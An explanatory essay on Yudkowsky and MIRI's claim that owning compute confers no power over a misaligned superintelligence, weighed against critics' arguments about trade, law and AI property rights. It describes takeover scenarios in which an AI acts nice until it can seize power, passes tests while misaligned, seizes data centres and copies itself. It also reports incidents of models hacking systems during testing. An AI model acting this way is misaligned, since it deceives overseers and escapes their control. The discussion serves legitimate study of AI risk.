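# Why Yudkowsky and MIRI hold that owning compute gives no power over a misaligned superintelligence

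## What do Yudkowsky and MIRI claim about ownership?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI has studied the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, according to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. Its president is Nate Soares, who previously worked at Microsoft and Google. In September 2025 the two published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. According to 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?*, they spent decades on research, then concluded that it would come too late and turned to warning the public. Soares summarized the book's thesis for the political scientist Yascha Mounk by saying that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence, the most likely outcome is that everybody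 on the planet dies.

Yudkowsky and MIRI conclude from this thesis that shares in an AI company, and the chips behind them, will do nobody any good unless the AI has the right goals. Others who also expect very powerful AI disagree. According to Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner and others think property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligence, so that a holder of OpenAI shares might one day trade them for moons and galaxies. If that view is right, it is urgent to decide who gets the shares.

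Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. MIRI's *The Problem* defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". The word "military" matters for ownership because property ultimately depends on somebody's ability to enforce it. Soares gave Mounk a narrower definition, an AI better than the best human at every mental task. Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals that its makers, or humanity, want it to pursue. A misaligned AI pursues different goals, and in MIRI's default case those goals give no weight to human welfare.

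### Title, possession and direction

Suppose a company owns a data centre that runs a superintelligence. The company has legal title to the building and the chips, which courts and police will enforce. It also has possession, because its staff can lock the doors and cut the power. It may or may not have direction, which means deciding what the AI running on the chips tries to achieve. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center", and Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) asks whether the company or the AI rules that country. Title and possession make the company the ruler only if it also has direction.

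At present, owning compute mostly does give a company power over its AI. A company that buys chips also houses them and chooses which models to train on them. But its control over how those models behave is already imperfect. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Soares gave Greenberg (2025) the example of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk thought Grok was too "woke" but could not simply turn the trait off, and after some retraining the model started declaring that it was Hitler. More recent cases are more serious. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during testing in May 2026, and that AI companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic conduct by frontier models. In all these cases, the companies failed to direct their models' behavior, but they kept their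 chips and could still retrain a model or switch it off.

MIRI claims that if a superintelligence is misaligned, its owner permanently loses direction of it, and title and possession then stop protecting the owner. The owner might not notice the loss. MIRI describes "Lay low and act nice until you have an opportunity to seize power" as a strategy that even fairly unintelligent humans can manage, so the AI in the example might pass every test even though the company had failed to give it the intended goals. The company would still hold the deeds and control the power switch, but it would already have lost direction, which made title and possession worth having. Once the AI could act decisively outside the building, the deeds and the switch would no longer protect the company either.

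The division into title, possession and direction is an aid to analysis and does not come from MIRI. The statement "owning compute confers no power over a misaligned superintelligence" summarizes the position and is not a quotation.

### The argument step by step

Set out in order, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. AI can go far beyond human ability.
2. A superintelligence will pursue goals.
3. Present training methods do not put the intended goals into it.
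4. More matter and energy serve almost any goal.
5. Humans could not stop a superintelligence from taking what it needs.
6. Human ownership therefore lapses, including ownership of the chips on which the AI runs.

MIRI's argument that AI has no ceiling at the human level is largely about hardware. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, but giving an AI ten times the computing power is sometimes just a matter of connecting ten times as many chips. The Go program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the game to beating any human player in three days. MIRI does not draw the consequence for owners, which is that extra chips make an AI more capable, and capability is what makes an AI with the wrong goals dangerous. A company that doubles the size of its data centre gets a stronger superintelligence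 but no more control over it.

MIRI wrote in *The Problem* that AI vastly outstrips humans at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, a critic replied that this was false of chess, essay writing and code, and a defender conceded that the passage was hyperbolic. The critic thought that a three-year window with roughly human-level AIs would make a takeover about three times less likely, since people could put those AIs to work on safety. If AI passed through the human range slowly, the company in the example would have more time in which its power switch still worked, but this would not by itself let the company direct any superintelligence that followed.

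MIRI expects AI to have goals because, in its view, solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour. To finish a long project, a system has to get round each obstacle and return to its target, much as the chess program Stockfish constantly changes its plans but always plays to win. This doesn't require feelings or human-like desires. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) recounts an example from the book in which OpenAI's model o1 was set to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems. When o1 found that the programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers, it got in through an open port and started the server itself. The example is good evidence of persistence but weaker evidence about goals of the AI's own, because people had given o1 the task.

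The argument depends mostly on the claim about training. In Soares's phrase, developers grow modern AIs rather than craft them. An automated process adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs look right, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the system is aiming at. This is why the book's slogan is "You don't get what you train for". Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, but it produced a taste for sweetness, which humans now satisfy with sucralose, a sweetener that contains no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's goals to diverge from its training in the same way.

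Greenberg objected to Soares that developers plainly control GPT-5 better than they controlled GPT-3. Soares answered that two theories predict this improvement equally well. Either developers are learning to instil the right goals, or the AIs have odd goals that happen to coincide with the right ones during training. Telling the theories apart requires looking at cases where their predictions differ, such as chatbots that encourage a user's psychosis even though they say, when asked, that they should not. This is a fair point about evidence, but if good behaviour cannot count in favour of alignment, Soares's case has to rest on the odd failures, on theory and on the comparison with evolution, which is a single example of a different process. Soares grants that natural selection is not the same as gradient descent, the method that adjusts an AI's numbers, and MIRI grants that deep learning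 is much less random than evolution.

An AI without the intended goals might still care slightly about people and leave its former owners with something. Yudkowsky and Soares address this possibility with a separate claim, that AI is "unlikely to care about us even a small amount". They call this claim relatively central in *Its Favorite Things*, the online supplement to the book's fifth chapter. The conclusion about ownership depends on it as much as on anything in the numbered list.

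MIRI argues that a superintelligence indifferent to humans would still dispossess them, because air, sunlight, water, food and the human body consist of matter or energy that it could put to other uses. (Yudkowsky has a separate essay on why it would not leave humans even their small share of the sunlight.) MIRI adds that humans could threaten a superintelligence by building another one with different goals, which gives it a reason to remove them as competitors. MIRI does not apply this to owners of compute in particular, but nobody is better placed to build a rival superintelligence than a company with a data centre, so on this reasoning owning the chips would single the company out as a threat.

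To judge whether people could resist a superintelligence, MIRI asks readers to imagine, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed and do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that physical experiments would slow them down, but still expects humans to fare like an eleventh-century army against a modern one. Yudkowsky (2026) wrote in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that a superintelligence could kill people as easily from a data centre in another country, so a rival firm with its own chips and guards would be no safer than the company in the example.

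### What MIRI states and what follows from it

MIRI states the first five steps outright in *The Problem*. It comes closest to the sixth when it contrasts superintelligence with ordinary powerful technology, which whoever builds it "has" and can use to gain an advantage. With smarter-than-human AI, MIRI writes, "the ASI has you" (ASI means artificial superintelligence). Yudkowsky and Soares discuss property in general in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another part of the book's online supplement. They write that humans "won't have the leverage to enforce property rights", and they compare human owners to mice who hold the legal title to a city. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Dos Capital*, attacked the "huge, bizarre, and unflagged presumption" that property rights as humans assign them will hold. A participant in the LessWrong discussion made the same point by describing a hundred dragons growing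 up in a city, all with different people who believe the dragons are theirs and will serve their interests.

The application to compute has to be inferred. Chips are property, so if a superintelligence can override human property rights in general, it can override ownership of the chips it runs on. This conclusion is a by-product of a larger argument. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a critical review in The Argument, lists three explicit premises in the book: a superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this are doomed. None of them is about ownership. The reviewer says the book also relies on two implicit premises for which Yudkowsky and Soares barely argue.

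The conclusion about ownership is in one respect easier to reach than the one about extinction, because the company in the example would lose its data centre even if the AI disempowered humanity but left everyone alive. Still, every step must be true. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. If extinction could happen only through the first five steps, each step, given the ones before it, would need to average about 98% probability for the total to reach 90%. Geoffrey Hinton, whom MIRI quotes in support, has said that 10% within twenty years would be a reasonable figure to give governments, and that he actually thinks the risk is more than 50%. Someone with Hinton's estimates would have strong reason to worry about alignment and still some reason to care who owns the chips.

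### From the 2008 chapter to the book

The core of the idea is much older than the book. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that an AI need neither hate nor love a person, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He imagined a fast-thinking AI that solves the problem of how proteins fold, has custom molecules made and delivered by courier, and within about a week has its own molecular machinery for rearranging matter. Such an AI, he wrote, "need not bother with marching robot armies or blackmail or subtle economic coercion". It would not need to buy anything or respect anyone's property rights, because it would no longer depend on the human economy. AI has since surpassed humans at predicting protein structures without anything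 like this happening, though the programs that did it were specialised tools and not the general intelligence Yudkowsky imagined.

Yudkowsky restated the point in economic terms in a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. As Caplan (2016) quotes it, an AI trying to make paperclips does not hate you, but it could make paperclips out of your atoms, so leaving you alive has an opportunity cost. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. By 2025 the argument depended less on the particular technology an AI might use. Yudkowsky and Soares now treat the method of takeover as a "hard call" that nobody can make in advance, but the outcome as an "easy call", just as one can be sure Stockfish will beat a human without knowing its moves.

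Yudkowsky and MIRI also changed their view of how much the builder matters, which bears more directly on ownership. The 2008 chapter described a "first-mover effect", in which the future depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses some threshold of intelligence, so the AI's goals already mattered more than who owned the machine. But the builder was still important, because a careful group might get the first AI right, and Yudkowsky thought raising a hundred million dollars for such an effort would be vastly easier than bringing about a global political change. MIRI was then close to some of the people who went on to build AI companies. In a passage of the book that *Book Review* quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that MIRI introduced the founders of what became Google DeepMind to their first major funder, one of the effects they now regard with "ambivalence or regret". MIRI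 no longer thinks any group could get the first superintelligence right with present methods. It holds that everyone would die whether a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship built it, and it wants governments to halt the work worldwide and tightly control the chips.

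## Would a superintelligence gain more by trading with owners or by taking what they own?

A superintelligence that could take anything it liked might still leave human property alone, either because it had plenty of resources elsewhere or because it gained more by trading with the owners. Effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, often argue that a superintelligence would not need Earth because the Solar System is huge. Yudkowsky replied in 2024, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, by calculating how much a superintelligence would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight.

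### The price of Earth's sunlight

Yudkowsky imagines superintelligences surrounding the Sun with a Dyson shell, a structure that collects its light as energy. Earth would lose its daylight unless they left a hole. To work out how much light the hole would let through, picture a sphere around the Sun whose radius is Earth's distance, d. All the Sun's light crosses this sphere, which has an area of 4πd². Earth has radius R and blocks a disc of area πR², so its share of the light is

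πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d².

Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun about 150 billion metres, so it receives roughly 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky applies the same fraction to the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, and gets $77.18.

Arnault could give a stranger $77 without noticing, but a stranger can't count on getting it. A superintelligence that left a hole in its shell would have slightly less energy for everything else it wanted, so it would need a reason to leave one. Readers objected that Arnault gives large sums to charity. Yudkowsky does not deny that Arnault does good, but replies that even someone who spent $77 at a time on random things would run out of money before paying for three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that.

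A superintelligence that wanted to keep people alive would not need a large Solar System to do it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky concludes that the size of the Solar System has almost no effect on whether people survive, which depends almost entirely on what the superintelligence wants.

The argument assumes that at least one superintelligence would want all the light. Yudkowsky's simplest reason for expecting this is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. This shows why companies want AIs that work hard on the tasks they set, but not why those AIs would want unlimited energy. Yudkowsky has two technical arguments for that, which he only sketches. The first is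 that a lazy AI might find that the easiest way to reach its goal was to build a successor that wasn't lazy. The second is that a goal covering the whole world is simpler than one with added limits on space, time and effort, so training is more likely to produce it.

### What comparative advantage assumes

Yudkowsky compares the idea that humans could pay a superintelligence for sunlight to getting $77 from Bernard Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Even if Arnault valued the Oreo at more than $77, he would buy it from whoever sold it most cheaply.

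People who expect trade to protect humans often cite comparative advantage, David Ricardo's result that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hotdogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
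| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. But Freedonia gives up 2.25 buns for each hotdog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5, so both countries gain if they trade two buns for each hotdog. For example, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs in 25 hours, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs in 45 hours, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs.

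The example compares trade with being left alone and does not consider conquest. Trade saves Freedonia one hour in 26, so it would do better to seize Sylvania's fields if that saved two hours. Yudkowsky points out that Ricardo's arithmetic assumes everyone's labour continues to exist, and for his purposes it must also assume that the Sylvanians keep their land. Once cars arrived, owners sent horses to glue factories because a horse's work did not always pay for its hay. Europeans did not always gain more from trading with Native Americans than from taking their land. Trade would save humanity only if people could turn $77 worth of sunlight into something that a superintelligence valued more than what it could make from the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if they could.

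A reply on LessWrong, *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, accepts these examples but explains them differently. In Ricardo's theorem, each party gains compared with being on its own, so the theorem applies only to parties who can refuse to trade, which means they must own themselves. Horses could never opt out, so the theorem never applied to them. The reply imagines an evil twin of Ricardo in whose model the dictator of England conquers Portugal. The dictator would still divide wine and cloth production efficiently between the two countries, but the Portuguese would get only what the dictator chose to give them, and they would die if they refused to take part.

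This correction leaves human owners worse off. On Yudkowsky's account, they lose their property because their work is worth less than the sunlight. If self-ownership is the missing condition, they could be very productive and still get nothing, since a superintelligence could force them to work.

### When self-interest protects an owner

For a superintelligence that gives no weight to the owner's welfare, the choice comes down to a comparison. Self-interest protects the property only if

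T ≥ U − C − P.

T is what the superintelligence gains by trading with an owner who keeps the property, and U is what it gains by taking the property and using it. C is what it gives up to take the property, and P is whatever it would lose through the reactions of other AIs. The inequality summarizes the dispute and does not come from Yudkowsky or his critics.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that T = 1, U = 100 and C = 5. If other AIs do nothing, P = 0, so taking the property brings in 95 while trade brings in 1, and the owner loses the property. If other AIs would impose losses of 100, taking it brings in −5, so the superintelligence does better to trade. The owner is equally weak in both cases, and only the other AIs' readiness to punish expropriation differs.

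A company that owns the data centre a superintelligence runs on does badly in this comparison. U is large, because the superintelligence needs chips to think. T is small, because the company can offer little except permission to use chips that the superintelligence is already using. The company might surrender in exchange for payment, since the superintelligence would save C if nobody resisted. With the invented numbers and P = 0, a peaceful handover would be worth up to 5 to the superintelligence, so the company would get a small payment but still lose the data centre.

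### Would people still be worth paying?

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that this is because humans can't communicate with ants, even though ants could do useful work. She estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of food a day and would work for perhaps $5. For that they could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria, whereas light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour. Ants could also clear pipes, mend cracks or leave people's houses when asked. But nobody can tell them what the job is or that there is a reward for doing it. AI systems can talk to humans, so this obstacle would not arise.

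The main answer in the comments on Grace's essay is that communication is only one of four conditions for trading with ants. The ants would also have to keep their bargains, and people would have to find tasks that ants do reliably. Most importantly, there would have to be no technology that did the same work with fewer resources. According to the commenter, humans fail this last condition because a superintelligence could always build something that does a human's job more efficiently. In the film *The Matrix*, machines use people to generate electricity. Real machines would not pay people to pedal generators, however well they could communicate with them, because there are better ways to make power.

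Grace agrees that AI will probably do everything humans do at some point, but she sees no reason why this must happen at the same moment that AI becomes very powerful. If she is right, powerful AIs could still have many small uses for people for a time. That period would end with superintelligence as MIRI defines it, which surpasses humans in every capacity, including economic ones.

Comparative advantage might keep people employed even then. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, give the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. In the same way, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might hire people to look after its servers so that it could use all its computing time to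 find primes. In return, it could give them something it found easy to produce, such as the formula for a vaccine.

Salib and Goldstein set two conditions for this to last. The AI must be short of a resource that human workers use little of, and it must always have a valuable use for one more unit of it. Chips can meet the first condition because people don't need AI chips to live, but energy can't, because people need it too. An AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They suggest that a very capable AI might solve its energy problem by building fusion reactors, after which chips would be the scarce resource. But an AI that builds a shell around the Sun still wants more energy, so their argument fails in the sunlight case.

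Their hopeful case also offers little comfort to people who own compute. If chips are what the AI lacks, a server technician is safe because technicians don't use up chips, but the company that owns the chips holds what the AI wants most. Salib and Goldstein note that AIs might buy resources from humans, but that this gives the AIs a reason for peace only until the sale is complete. The company could sell its chips once, and afterwards its people would have only their labour to offer.

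### Would conflict cost more than it gained?

Salib and Goldstein also argue that current law pushes humans and AIs into conflict. A company that owns an AI with the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the state will back the company. The AI therefore has a reason to strike first. They model this as a game in which each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

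Salib and Goldstein propose to give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Humans and AIs could then make many small deals, each worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side would have 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. Mutual attack is also a stable outcome, because neither side wants to keep the peace if it expects the other to attack. Legal rights would help by showing the AIs that humans intended to cooperate.

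The result depends on how patient the AI is. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means giving less weight to later gains, and write that including it would generally only mean more rounds of trade. But if each round counts for less than 99.94% of the one before, the total gains from trade never reach 5,000, the prize for a successful attack, however long the trade lasts. A very patient AI would still gain more by trading in this model. A bigger difficulty is that the model fixes the prize for attacking while the gains from trade keep growing. An AI that could build machines to replace the people it defeated would also keep earning after its victory, so even a very patient AI might prefer to attack.

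Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain every AI. If the first AIs that humans might grant rights to can already defeat humans easily and without human help, they write, "We are dead either way." They think only an extraordinarily powerful AI could do this. It would need cheap weapons that killed people but left the world's resources intact, and it would have to act too fast for the losing side to destroy those resources out of spite. MIRI's superintelligence, which thinks at ten thousand times human speed, sounds much like such an AI. The two sides mostly disagree about how much AIs could do before they became that powerful, and rights for AIs might well make that period safer.

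The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, goes further and asks what would happen if humans could neither punish a superintelligence nor escape from it. His superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans produce. If it steals everything, people stop producing much. If it takes only a share, they carry on. Let S be what it gets by stealing everything in the first period, s what it can steal in each later period, and X what it would get from a tax in every period. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. It will prefer to tax if

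δ(S − s) ≥ S − X.

With the invented values S = 10, s = 2 and X = 6, the AI taxes people as long as δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because a digital mind with backups has no natural lifespan. He also considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything. People could then refuse to produce more than they need to live on, and the AI might pay them in advance to produce more. In his analysis, the worst outcome occurs only if the AI has no patience and humans can neither punish it nor flee to a rival AI.

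In all of these cases, the superintelligence needs what humans produce. Thompson justifies this in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage, and the model does not let the superintelligence replace people with machines. If it could, being patient would give it more reason to do so, because the effort of building the machines would come once and the benefit would last. Thompson briefly discusses a self-sufficient superintelligence that harms people as a side effect, and suggests that people might bribe it to stop. But their bribe would be much like the Oreo, because a self-sufficient superintelligence could by definition get what it needed without them.

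Even where the model holds, property is not protected. The superintelligence in the tax scenario never trades, because it always gains more by taxing, and it leaves people only enough to keep them working. The owner of a data centre would fare worse than a zinc miner. A miner who loses everything stops digging, so the superintelligence has a reason to leave the miner something, but chips keep running even if their owner is left with nothing. People who make new chips would have some protection for as long as the superintelligence needed them, but because of their work rather than anything they owned.

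### What if it cared very slightly?

A superintelligence might spare people for reasons other than profit. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, made this argument in the comments on an essay by Soares. Humans care a little about what other creatures want, even creatures with no power over them, and Christiano finds it plausible that AIs will too. If a superintelligence gave a trillionth of its resources to the wishes of weaker beings, he argued, the people alive today could live long and happy lives. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

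A reader of the sunlight essay made a related objection to the comparison with Arnault, that humanity would be asking only for what it already has, not for a gift. The reader suggested a closer comparison, in which a founder's company makes $77 a year. Arnault takes it over and builds it up until it makes $170 billion a year, and the founder asks for a pension of $77. This describes humanity's position better. But the real Arnault might well agree because he is human and would feel some sympathy for the founder, and the dispute is over whether a superintelligence would feel any.

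If the superintelligence cared slightly about humans, that would add a term to the left side of the inequality. With the invented numbers and P = 0, it would have to value the owner's keeping the property at 94 or more. It could have enough resources to bear that loss easily and still not care enough to accept it. If it set aside a trillionth of the Sun's output for humans, that would be more than four hundred times the energy human bodies need, but only about 1/450 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A trillionth of the output of several hundred stars could match Earth's sunlight, but the superintelligence would probably have to decide what to do with the Sun before it reached the others. If it set aside so little for humans, it might keep them alive in an artificial habitat and still take the Earth.

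Soares accepts that a trillionth might be enough if the superintelligence cared about existing people in exactly the right way. He doubts that it would, and thinks that getting an AI to care even a little in the right way is almost as hard as fully solving alignment. An AI could care about something close to human welfare and satisfy that preference using fewer resources with beings it designed. Others in these discussions worried that an AI with a faint interest in people might treat them in ways worse than death. Christiano's comparison with humans is some evidence that powerful minds can be kind to weak ones, but humans are only one species and have not been kind to most animals.

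If Christiano is right, extinction is less likely than Yudkowsky and Soares believe. But owning shares would bring little extra benefit, because a superintelligence that cared slightly about people would have no particular reason to give former shareholders more than anyone else.

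## Could law or possession of the chips protect the owners?

Few owners could defend their property alone. They rely on courts and police, who rely on most people's support. A large enough majority could change the law and rob a minority, but in most countries this is rare. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, who works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, uses Alaska to explain why. Property there, excluding federal property, is worth about $1 trillion. Assadi points out that the other forty-nine states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a civil war. Other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they hold back mainly because everybody would then wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing.

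The Bolsheviks tried something close to total expropriation between 1918 and 1921, when they nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned the peasants' crops. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so expropriation wasn't the only cause.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, an essay by Katja Grace, explains how law could hold even among agents who feel nothing for each other. Grace treats law as a promise by a very large group to take the victim's side whenever some members try to dominate others. Anyone who wants to break the promise has to recruit a majority in secret, and each person they approach may report them. If the plot succeeds, the winners form a smaller group that now has practice in robbing minorities, so many of them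 should fear becoming the next victims. Neither obstacle depends on kindness, but Grace adds that sympathy and conformity may also hold human law together, and AIs might lack both.

Law of this kind would raise P, the loss that other AIs would impose on a superintelligence for taking an owner's property.

### One AI or many?

Grace's argument depends on there being several parties, none of them stronger than all the rest combined. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this will hold. One AI might make a breakthrough and use its head start to dominate the others. Several AIs might instead build a single successor to represent their combined goals, or merge to avoid the losses from competing. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the outcome hard to predict, and say only that a plan that needs rival AIs is off to a bad start.

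Yudkowsky and MIRI count any amount of machinery as one AI if it does not seriously compete with itself. A million copies of a model running in rival companies' data centres would be one AI if they all worked towards the same end. The number of companies is therefore a poor guide to how many parties might enforce a law.

Yudkowsky had argued about this with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, in blog posts that MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In one exchange, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that had goals unlike ours and was the only one with advanced nanotechnology. He gave it a payoff of 10 for sharing the technology and trading, and 1,000 for taking over the universe. Hanson agreed that an AI that saw itself in a total war would fight. But he wrote that people can see any big new technology as a total war, and he wanted an argument that AI was more winner-take-all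 than everything before it. He estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario required an AI's capacity to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky answered that he expected some years of progress up to a critical point, and that a leap that took two years would still support his argument.

The figures of 10 and 1,000 are invented and rest on the assumption that nobody can stop the takeover, so they don't help settle whether an AI would face rivals strong enough to punish it.

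Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI can do everything it needs by itself. He thinks this is unlikely, and puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster, at 5 to 10%. The estimate depends on how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates if this number is above one and fizzles out if it is below one. Based on AI's record so far, Assadi thinks the odds that it is above one are about even. He then lowers his estimate because developers would not have time to add many chips during an explosion. He also expects AIs to work alongside people for a long time, because AIs are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. Some of the weaknesses he listed, such as trouble with online shopping, have already shrunk, so that period may be shorter than he expected.

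A critic in the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's *The Problem* is more confident that there will be many AIs, and expects dozens or hundreds of designs working in competing firms. He compares a rogue AI firm to a cat-food company that stages a coup to seize the world's resources. The company would lose to governments that specialise in preventing coups, while its rivals won its customers by trying new flavours. The rogue AI firm would face every other AI firm and every government with AI of its own. Another participant replies that the firms' AIs might be copies of a few scheming models, and that two copies of a paperclip maximiser have no reason to fight over which of them makes the paperclips. The critic thinks people could identify and exclude such models. That would require a reliable test for scheming, but MIRI's case rests partly on the claim that an AI could behave well until it no longer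 had to.

### Hen's eggs and a city of mice

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if many AIs with different goals needed property rights among themselves, those rights would not cover humans. Two AIs could agree on what belongs to each of them without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to people. An AI that robbed humans would not alarm the others, just as a farmer who takes eggs from his hens does not make his neighbours think he is a thief. Humans didn't respect the property of dodos, and until fairly recently they often didn't respect that of humans from other cultures. Yudkowsky and Soares expect all the AIs to prefer property rights that exclude humans to a "joint hallucination" in which slow primates control nearly everything.

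They add that AIs may not have to guess whether another AI will steal from them. The AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can check them, or jointly build a third AI that both sides trust. Humans couldn't join in, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. This matters for Grace's argument about fear, because an AI that can read another's intentions doesn't need to infer them from how the other treated humans.

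Assadi doubts that AIs will coordinate so well. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer. Less capable AIs might be no better than humans at checking the enforcer, which would give them a reason to prefer older and simpler rules. But *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), the abstract of a University of Oxford lecture, gives a reason to expect AIs to value the rule of law less than people do. People benefit from rules because they forget things, play favourites and struggle to coordinate in large numbers, and AIs may not have those limits.

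Yudkowsky and Soares end their argument by imagining a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require the human residents to obey the mice, who make decisions by running across a board with options written on it. They predict, without claiming certainty, that the humans would end up with almost all the power. They argue that the starting position is too far from equilibrium to last, even though nobody could predict the day of the revolution or the form of the next government.

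The mouse city example is persuasive partly because mice can't read a deed or hire a lawyer. Small children and people with dementia can't manage property either, yet they mostly keep it, even though other people make all the decisions. The adults in charge may love them or expect to grow old themselves, and other adults will punish anyone who steals from them. Humans in the mouse city have no such reasons to protect the mice, and Yudkowsky and Soares assume that AIs wouldn't have any to protect us.

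Hanson, MIRI's best-known opponent on this question, accepted part of this conclusion in 2008. He wrote that future people and machines would not enforce a system that gave most income to a few "ancients", meaning survivors from an earlier era. He thought they probably would enforce limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, "just to keep peace among future folks". Those rights would give unproductive humans a tiny share of a vast income, which would be plenty to live on. On this view, a person might keep a house and garden, but someone who owned much of the world's compute would be more like the ancients, whose claims would not be enforced.

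Yudkowsky asked Hanson to explain exactly how a poor majority of AIs would come to reject the old legal system, and Hanson said he would consider writing about it. If AIs can agree to cancel large claims, Hanson needs a reason why they would stop before the small ones. Yudkowsky now predicts a revolution in the mouse city, but he does not describe the process he had asked Hanson to explain.

### Why AIs might spare idle owners

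Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, argued that people should worry less about whether AIs share their values and more about whether they share their laws. He compared life among far more capable robots to retiring abroad, where a retiree has few skills to sell and mainly needs the locals to respect property. If the robots use the same law among themselves as they use with people, he wrote, people could live comfortably on their savings. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, objects that an AI that actually wanted what people want would be far better than a good trading partner, which is true but doesn't help anyone who has failed to build such an AI.

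A reader of Yudkowsky's sunlight essay extended the legal argument. He argued that AIs will come into existence inside a working system of property and contract, and that countries with tiny armies mostly escape invasion because compromise usually leaves the stronger country better off than war. He expected AIs, not human police, to restrain superintelligences by enforcing laws descended from ours. He compared a misaligned AI to a completely selfish man who obeys the law because he would lose business partners and perhaps his freedom if he broke it. The comparison shows that bad goals alone don't make an agent a thief. But the selfish man obeys only while others can punish him, so the argument works only if others can punish the AI too.

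Neither Hanson nor this reader explained in detail why AIs would punish theft from humans in particular. Assadi does, and unlike Salib and Goldstein he doesn't assume that AIs will want human labour. He imagines a future in which people do no useful work and live off land and shares, while AIs weaker than the best ones still earn wages and save. If the best AIs rob humans for being useless, the weaker ones will see that they face the same risk once newer models replace them. They will then have less reason to work and save, which will leave the best AIs worse off.

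Filan pressed Assadi on what would happen if some AIs never became obsolete. Assadi answered that robbing humans might still cause something like a general strike among the other AIs. Filan replied that the best AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. This is a serious problem for anyone who owns compute, because an AI that seizes a data centre can turn it into more copies of itself, as Americans who conquered Alaska could not do with land. Assadi replied that computers are much easier to destroy than land, so the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck their own.

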